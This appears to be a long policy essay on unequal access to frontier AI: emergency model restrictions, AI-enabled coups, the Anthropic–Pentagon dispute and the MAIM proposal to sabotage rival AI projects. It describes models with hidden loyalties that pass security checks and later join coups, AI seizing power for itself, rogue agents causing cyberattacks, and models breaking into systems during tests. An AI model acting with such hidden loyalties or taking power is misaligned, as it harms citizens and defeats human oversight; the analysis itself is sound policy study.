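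Decisions about access are hard to appeal. American export law exempts licensing decisions from most of the court review that other agency decisions face, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A company that follows an informal request, as OpenAI did, has no order to challenge. An organisation that a developer turns away may not know whether the developer or the government made the decision, so it doesn't know whom to appeal to.

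The directive's best feature in practice was that it lasted less than three weeks. But nobody could have known on 12 June that it would end so soon, so a hospital that had built Fable 5 into its software had to plan as if the model might never return.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concedes that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. If officials published the benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its skills, and an attacker could learn which kinds of intrusion the NSA thinks AI can now carry out. With a full list of partners, thieves would also know where to look for the model.

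There is also a case for giving the government some power to act quickly. Someone who has got past a model's safeguards can do harm within hours, while a normal federal rule takes months to write. Warning the public before a shutdown would give attackers time to use what they had found. The companies' own record strengthens the case, since by August Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

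These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret and acting before explaining why, but not hiding who may apply, what a partner must show or how long a restriction can last. The American security clearance system already makes this distinction. The government keeps its secrets and many of its investigative sources hidden, but it publishes the guidelines for granting a clearance, and rejected applicants generally receive reasons and can appeal.

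Preparation would also have reduced the drawbacks of acting quickly. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, says the groundwork and expert staff were lacking because officials had earlier dismissed AI risks. He says this left an "almost vibes-based system" of approval. Khan worked for an administration of the other party, but Kessler's testimony that no other agency reviewed the June decision is consistent with his complaint.

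The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a congressional override. Under such a law, officials could still have cut off Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. If the law had set a 14-day limit, they would have had to publish their reasons by 26 June, the day the department sent its second letter, or let the restriction end.

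## Unequal access inside a country: the state, company insiders and citizens

Even with a 14-day limit on emergency restrictions, officials and a company's staff could have access to a powerful model while the public does not. They could use it to gain or keep power over their fellow citizens.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A small group cannot seize a country alone. It needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to pass on orders, and technicians to keep the networks running, and any of them may refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

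*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could do this work instead. A very small group, or even one person, could then take power, including in an established democracy.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 10,000 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If AI cuts the number of people to 50, that chance rises to 0.999^50, or about 95 per cent. Real people influence one another's decisions, so a large conspiracy is more likely to stay secret than this calculation implies, but it still has many more chances to be exposed than a small one.

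Copies of an AI model differ much less than people do. If 10,000 copies of one model receive the same illegal order, probably nearly all will obey or nearly all will refuse. Citizens might be better protected by a model that reliably refused than by any army, but they would lose that protection entirely if the model reliably obeyed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and who can change it later.

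The commitment problem can also arise inside a country. A ruler who will soon no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials cannot credibly promise to respect their rights afterwards. Opponents who expect this have a reason to strike or revolt while the ruler still needs their cooperation, and the ruler has a reason to crack down first. No government has yet been in this position, so this is only a prediction from the theory.

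### Three risk factors

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. American soldiers swear an oath to the constitution and must refuse plainly unlawful orders. A head of state could replace many of them with AI systems that obey no one else, and could do so openly, in the name of efficiency.

The second is hidden loyalty. Someone who controls a model's training could make it secretly serve one person while behaving normally in tests. The report's example is a military robot that passes its security checks and later joins a coup. If such a model helped train its successors, it could give them the same loyalty.

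The third is exclusive access to capabilities that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Company insiders always have a new model to themselves for a while before its release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that companies use only internally, warns that a company could acquire intelligence and hacking capabilities like those of a state without a state's democratic checks. It also describes how a company could gain such power unintentionally if a government comes to depend on its AI for critical operations.

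To prevent all this, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to prohibit their models from helping with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several institutions. A legislature's investigators could then search the executive's records for abuses using a model about as good as the executive's own. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If two suppliers' models guarded the same military network, one might detect that the other had started following orders from someone it shouldn't obey.

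These checks work only if the institutions are independent. Five agencies whose heads all owe their jobs to one president provide little more protection than one agency. The government's trusted-partner list has a similar weakness, because outsiders can't tell whether it includes any institution able to check the executive.

### How soon could this happen?

Soldiers are hard to replace with AI. It can help plan an operation, but people still hold streets, guard prisoners and repair vehicles. Even with its drones, Azerbaijan had to send infantry on foot to take Shusha. The coup argument concerns future systems that outperform people, and nobody knows when an army could rely on them. But a ruler might need to replace only some key units, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

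Another objection is that rival developers are too close behind for anyone to have exclusive access for long. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months on hacking tasks, and a lead of that size in today's models would hardly let an executive overthrow a government. The lead might matter more if AI takes over AI research, because a company could then make much more progress in the same few months. This part of the argument depends heavily on how fast progress would then be, which Davidson also studies, as AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) notes. A government can also widen the gap by cutting off everyone else, as the Commerce Department briefly did in June 2026.

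Sharing a dangerous model with more institutions increases the risk that an employee will misuse it or a thief will copy it. That risk is much smaller if the developer keeps the weights and gives each institution monitored access. Investigators may also have more need for a model that can read millions of documents than for one that can break into a power grid. Access can therefore be shared without giving hacking tools to the public, though companies and spy agencies would have to trust more people than they would like.

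A commenter in the online discussion of the coup report sees some good news in the scenario. If an AI system took over a country and handed power to the person who had asked for it, its developers would at least have made it obedient. The commenter adds that the plotters would be taking a great risk, because they would have few people to control the AI, and a disobedient system could keep the power for itself.

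### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best data on AI and domestic control concern facial recognition, a much simpler technology than powerful AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

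Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition. A simple comparison of unrest and purchases could mislead, because a city that expects trouble may buy cameras before any protest occurs. People protest less in heavy rain, and the weather on a particular day gives police no other reason to buy more or less facial recognition. If purchases rise after weather that favours protest, the unrest is the likely cause.

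In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more of the high-resolution cameras that go with it. Beraja and colleagues found that good weather, which tends to bring people out to protest, had less of this effect in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes the result as a cycle in which governments use AI to quell dissent and their spending helps the AI industry innovate.

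The evidence that unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition is stronger than the evidence that those purchases reduce protest. The first finding relies on weather, which is close to random. But places that buy more facial recognition may also hire more police, make more concessions to protesters or keep more protests out of the news, and any of these could make them look calmer in the data.

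Surveillance also has limits. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions even though the cities were full of cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the economic damage and the spread of the virus gave it other reasons to drop them.

The study is now fairly old and covers an older technology, facial recognition. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but an officer still has to make the arrest, so a crackdown still needs many of the people who could stop it by refusing to take part. Newer models could do more of the work between identifying a protester and making an arrest, such as reading messages, working out who organised a protest and deciding whom to question.

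### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In the United States, the clearest dispute over such uses began with a contract worth up to $200 million between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had no general objection to military work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He lists intelligence analysis and simulation among the military's uses of its Claude models.

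The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court filing in which Anthropic says the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

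Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit. They may differ because Michael was describing terms that Anthropic had offered to drop, or because the two sides read the same terms differently.

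The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that officials also threatened to compel the company to supply Claude without its limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling its supply implies that the government can't do without it.

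Amodei refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws. Anthropic interprets the letter it received as much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, barring customers only from using Claude directly in Pentagon contracts (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

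### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the designation on 26 March | Judges refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, on 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |
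| Later steps | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October; the government opposed it on 18 November |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by punishing the company for criticising it. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Officials argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery, but Lin found that the company had no hidden way into models on national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also noted that officials had continued to discuss working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had thought the company was a saboteur.

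The most severe measure was the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no law authorised it (National Law Review, *Anthropic v. DoW*). Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The judges in Washington instead asked whether Anthropic's control over Claude created a risk, whatever either side's motives. The majority accepted that the company might mean well, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. In her view, a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the kind of risk for which this law allows blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

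Henderson's reading seems better for a law about supply chains. A buyer who knows what a product will not do can plan around it or buy something else, whereas sabotage works because the buyer does not know about it. The majority has a point that a supplier could add new restrictions in an update, but a contract could require the supplier to disclose them.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that other federal agencies can still use it. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's argument that the case raises no question important enough for the full court.

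Anthropic has survived the dispute. It listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Michael again called it a supply chain risk the next day. Two weeks after the listing, Anthropic was among the companies that met officials to discuss the White House accord, as CNA reports.

### Who took the work

OpenAI and Google replaced Anthropic on the classified networks. Michael said the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the move by late July, with minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation*. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work by October. The change therefore took roughly seven months. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign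 against Iran because the model was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", a phrase that Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI names three red lines: domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It runs the models on cloud servers, not on drones or other devices in the field, and says that its own filters let it check that nobody crosses these lines.

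The Decoder points out that the phrase gives the Pentagon wide discretion, and asks why the Pentagon accepted such limits from OpenAI after refusing them from Anthropic. OpenAI's red lines add little to existing law unless it can block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, and in that case the Washington court's reasoning would seem to make OpenAI a supply chain risk too. Personal hostility may explain part of the difference in treatment, since Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

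### Who should decide

The Pentagon's strongest argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the San Francisco ruling underrates the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of something a mission depends on. The coup argument supports him, because a company that could decide how an army fights would have the unchecked power that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

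A supplier can reply that it knows better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, and that it shares responsibility if a weapon relying on the model kills the wrong people. "Lawful" is also a weak limit on surveillance. The government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, often in secret. American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, under rules that lawmakers did not write with AI in mind. A model could combine millions of these records into a file on every citizen before Congress or a court considered whether that should be legal.

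These claims are compatible as long as the government decides what its forces do and each company decides what it will sell. They conflict when one side leaves the other without an alternative. Anthropic would have had a veto if no other company could supply a comparable model, but the Pentagon replaced it in seven months. Hegseth's ban could have deprived Anthropic of every customer that also worked for the military, and the government could have used the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the uses it had refused. The Pentagon was entitled to switch suppliers, but it had a poor case for doing more than that.

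The ease of replacing Anthropic also shows how little one company's refusal protects citizens. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 could not replace their special forces, but a government that wants a model for mass surveillance needs only one capable developer to agree, or an open-weight model that it can run without permission. A law that bound every agency and supplier would protect citizens more, and elected representatives would have made it. The Pentagon presented its demand as a matter of principle, so the dispute alone is weak evidence that it planned mass surveillance of Americans.

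### How to tell that power has shifted

Access to AI has shifted power toward a government if it can now do something to its citizens that once required the help of people who would have refused. Staffing can provide evidence of this. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. If an agency achieved similar coverage with a few hundred staff, and carried on after many of them resigned in protest, AI would have removed the staff's ability to stop the surveillance by refusing to take part. A small staff alone would be weaker evidence, because the agency may only have become better at lawful work.

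A fall in protest is harder to interpret, because it could mean that people are frightened, that the government has met their demands or that they have moved their complaints online. The best evidence would come from places that received the technology for reasons unrelated to unrest, such as a supplier's installation schedule. If protest fell there while wages, prices and public anger stayed similar to those elsewhere, surveillance would be the most likely cause. Researchers would also need a count of protests that did not depend on the local press.

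A third sign would be that courts and legislatures could no longer discover or reverse what the executive does with AI. That has not happened in the Anthropic dispute, where a judge examined the Pentagon's reasons, called them baseless and struck down one of its designations. But she could do so because Anthropic knew what had happened to it and could afford to sue. A citizen singled out by a classified system may never find out, so a lack of lawsuits would be poor evidence that nobody had misused it. Inspectors from outside the executive would need to see the system's logs, including how many people it had searched for and on whose orders.

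## The proposal to deter an AI monopoly by sabotage

A small group with exclusive use of a very capable model would alarm foreign governments as well as people in its own country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that saw a rival nearing dominant AI would disable the rival's project before the model was finished, and that the expectation of this would stop anyone from trying for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

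The proposal addresses the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might find a way to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate. The rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system, so they would have reason to stop the project in either case.

MAIM would let each state that can sabotage a major AI project veto the others' projects. Weaker states would get no veto, and the wider strategy would also keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading. Access would still be unequal, but no single state would have a monopoly.

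### From espionage to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures. The right-hand column of the table adds what the target would probably notice.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Steals information about how far the project has got | Nothing, if it works |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil training data, model weights or chip production | A disappointing model, with no obvious cause |
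| Overt cyberattack | Disables a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | A shutdown, and soon a suspect |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres | Destruction, usually with a known culprit |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | An international crisis or a war |

*Superintelligence Strategy* says physical attacks on AI projects would probably be unnecessary. To keep the conflict limited, it proposes that states discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks that could disable a project without missiles. Inspections would help states distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI.

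*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that states should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as an escalation. This is a lot to ask, because security weak enough to let China sabotage an American laboratory could also let a criminal gang steal its model.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear threat to answer an attack with a devastating counterattack. But under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI before the rival had used it against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the American strikes left inspectors unable to find its uranium.

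### Seeing how close a rival is

China could probably follow American projects closely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that American security will be too weak to stop Chinese spies from tracking technical progress. It adds that doubt about whether today's language models can lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China. Beijing might therefore have good information about an American project and still not see it as a threat.

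Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. A laboratory could cross the line gradually, as its staff reviewed less and less of the work, without constructing a building that satellites could photograph.

False alarms are the other danger. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies recognise nine in ten of those bids but also raise the alarm over one in ten harmless projects. Of every 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

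In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that states might attack prematurely because of poor intelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar point about sudden advances that catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. They are right that any race would have these problems, but a false alarm is more dangerous when officials have already agreed that an alarm justifies sabotage. The inspections that would prevent false alarms also do not exist yet.

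### Whether sabotage buys enough time

Frontier AI development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Sabotage today could therefore cause a long delay.

Destroying what the developer had learned would be harder. Engineers can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere, and they would still remember their methods after losing a data centre. The attacker would also have to find every site that could take over the work. Iraq put more people and money into a secret programme after the attack on Osirak, and a state might do the same after an attack on its AI project.

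The necessary delay depends on how fast AI could improve itself. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, the rival would have to act before that process began, with less evidence of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might then need earlier red lines.

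Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. This disagreement matters more than the details of sabotage, because a country would have little reason to risk war over a short lead, like the one Glasswing gave.

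Better protection of AI projects could also make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A rival that could no longer corrupt a training run would have to either bomb the data centre or do nothing.

### Signalling that the attack is limited

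An attacker that wants to avoid war has to convince the target that it will stop once it has disabled the AI project. Covert sabotage is a poor way to do this because, if engineers cannot tell whether a failed training run was an attack or a mistake, their government learns nothing about who objected to the project or what would satisfy them.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever is responsible. They also say that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage can raise the cost of a project, but it is hard to see how a rival could learn this from it.

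An American government that could not identify the attacker might also respond to the wrong country. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested a related problem. Groups of 10 to 16 people played senior American officials for two hours and advised the president on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second of two turns, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Across four runs with different players, the preferred response varied widely depending on whether players blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, and the different responses were incompatible.

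The exercise did not involve a rival's AI lead, and four short games cannot show what a real government would do. But real officials, like the players, would have to decide whom to blame before responding. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) also note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an aggressor who does not expect to be caught has no reason to fear retaliation. Attacks that nobody can trace may therefore be the easiest to carry out and the hardest to limit.

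The motive for an attack on a data centre can be unclear even when the attacker is known, because the same building may train a model, process bank payments and store military files. An attack would be good evidence for MAIM if the attacker had demanded that a particular AI project stop, or had passed over easier targets to hit the site where developers were training the model. Damage to a data centre during a wider war is much weaker evidence, since armies have long attacked communications and power systems.

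Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence, because it responds to a bid for total dominance. They expect international norms to shift as governments understand the stakes. Until then, an American president would probably regard the bombing of a data centre in Texas as an attack on the United States, even if the attacker said its aims were limited.

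### Why the target might carry on

A state might continue its AI project even if it believed the threat of sabotage. Rehman and colleagues argue that abandoning the project would leave the state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and sabotage works nine times in ten and does no other harm. Continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, while stopping is worth 0, so the state continues.

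Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay to protect the project. If protection raised the total cost to 15, continuing would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, and the state would stop. But if protection also cut sabotage's success rate to eight in ten, continuing would be worth 20 − 15 = 5 again. The reply therefore works only if protection is expensive and not very effective.

The attacker could instead threaten harm beyond the loss of the project. In the original example, damage worth 10 from each successful attack would reduce the value of continuing to 5 − 9 = −4. That would mean moving to the later stages in the table, where the target is most likely to retaliate.

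Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not deter the target. Sabotage would still slow the project, and a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but it is a weaker claim than the original claim that the threat alone would restrain everyone.

They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. But this example also counts against MAIM, because a Chinese hacker who shut down the power plant next to an American data centre would risk that nuclear response.

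### Would states strike at all?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study what could push a state towards a preventive attack in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match people across a wide range of tasks. They are among the writers most doubtful that such an attack would happen, while Hendrycks and colleagues are among the most confident that it would.

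The odds of war depend heavily on what leaders believe AI will do. In his discussion of the study, Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. They may make war more likely if they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, but if they keep quiet, they have to hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. MAIM has the same problem, because it can restrain leaders only if they believe AI will transform the balance of power, and that belief would also tempt them to attack.

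Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney suspect that governments lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on its data centres. That is probably true, but agencies prepare many attacks that political leaders never order.

Rendall and colleagues point to fear of nuclear retaliation and disbelief in superintelligence, which both make an attack less likely. But that disbelief could also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of their own AI, and it might fade. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

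Their example of a government that did take the nuclear risk is the Kennedy administration in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and equally clear evidence of a training run would be hard to get. He also chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which suggests that a frightened government may first look for an option short of an attack.

Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Each side might act quickly because it feared, rightly or wrongly, that the other's AI could disable its nuclear forces. This route to war seems more plausible than a sudden attack on a distant data centre, because China and the United States already have a dispute over Taiwan and military plans for it.

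### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the possibility of attack is a reason not to race to build superintelligence. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

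The first consequence is a risk of war. If American officials think a Chinese superintelligence would threaten their country's survival, Chinese officials will think the same of an American one. China might then attack with conventional weapons or cyberattacks and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk: the rival does not understand what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can win the race. The first contradicts the case for racing, the second is probably impossible for such a large project, and the third means the racing state could lose.

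The second consequence is a greater risk of losing control of the AI. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up, and fast improvement leaves its developers the least time to make it safe. The third is that a system that could defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers enormous power at home. A democracy that won the race might stop being a democracy, which would defeat much of the purpose of winning.

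Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a less hopeful model, the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the model less stable.

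The table uses invented payoffs to show the difference for a state deciding whether to race.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, but in the trust dilemma it is better only if the rival is likely enough to race. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so the state should hold back if q is above two-thirds. The worst outcome for the state, worth 0, is to hold back while the rival races. If inspectors would detect a cheating rival early enough to raise that value to 1.5, the state should hold back if q is above one-third.

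Being able to sabotage a cheating state's AI project would have the same effect, so MAIM and an inspection agreement could support each other. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves argue that wary states would not accept a halt in development unless they could both detect and stop violations.

Which model fits depends on whether racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. A leader who thinks the dangers of war and lost control are small will see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make inspection practical. This assumption looks doubtful, because the most capable models of 2026 came from companies that sold versions of them to the public, and the same chips can train a model or serve customers.

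Other proposals try to make a rival's lead less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM.

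In the bargaining example, such defences would make the weaker side expect a smaller fall in its chances of winning, so it would have less reason to attack now. They would also provoke a rival less than sabotage would. But they would help only if ordinary preparation could protect a country from a superintelligent opponent, which supporters of MAIM doubt.

### When players fall behind in a simulated race

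*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of powerful AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) explains that players usually form four teams, each representing a key actor in the race, such as the American or Chinese government. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has been growing. Technology companies often promise governments safety but give it low priority internally.

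In the game, disrupting chip supplies slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This is evidence against the expectation that sabotage would bring a long and peaceful delay.

The game shows that people who accept the premise can persuade themselves to attack, but not how likely real leaders are to accept it, because the players know from the start that AI may transform the world. The players also risk no lives by misjudging a rival's response. "Sometimes" could mean two sessions or half of them, and the growing concern could reflect real events, new players or changes to the game.

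### Regional rivals and their patrons

MAIM is mainly about the United States, China and perhaps Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. Weaker countries could also draw the leading powers into a war.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine this second possibility by asking whether conflicts such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between regional powers are really much less important sources of catastrophe than direct conflict between great powers. One of their models multiplies four things: how often such conflicts occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail.

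Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 10 regional conflicts in a decade. Great powers take opposite sides in 30 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of those become dangerous. Diplomats calm 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the other 20 per cent lead to war between great powers. The expected number of such wars is 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06 a decade. If AI shortened the time for decisions and diplomats succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, the expected number would double to 0.12 with the same number of regional conflicts.

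Kempkey and colleagues review research and historical cases to judge whether AI would push each factor up or down, but they do not put numbers like these into the model. They express their confidence in words from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent. The words apply only to the direction of a change, not its size, so a "likely" increase in risk could still be tiny.

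They consider three ways in which regional conflicts could make a great-power war more likely:

- **Patrons join opposite sides.** They call this "somewhat likely" to increase the risk, a phrase that is not on the British scale. Their examples include the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan, which they say now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time.
- **Relations between great powers deteriorate.** They think regional conflicts are likely to become more destabilising as disinformation spreads and countries change patrons. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.
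- **Wars become testing grounds for military AI.** They think this is likely to speed up the arms race. Whether it makes war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

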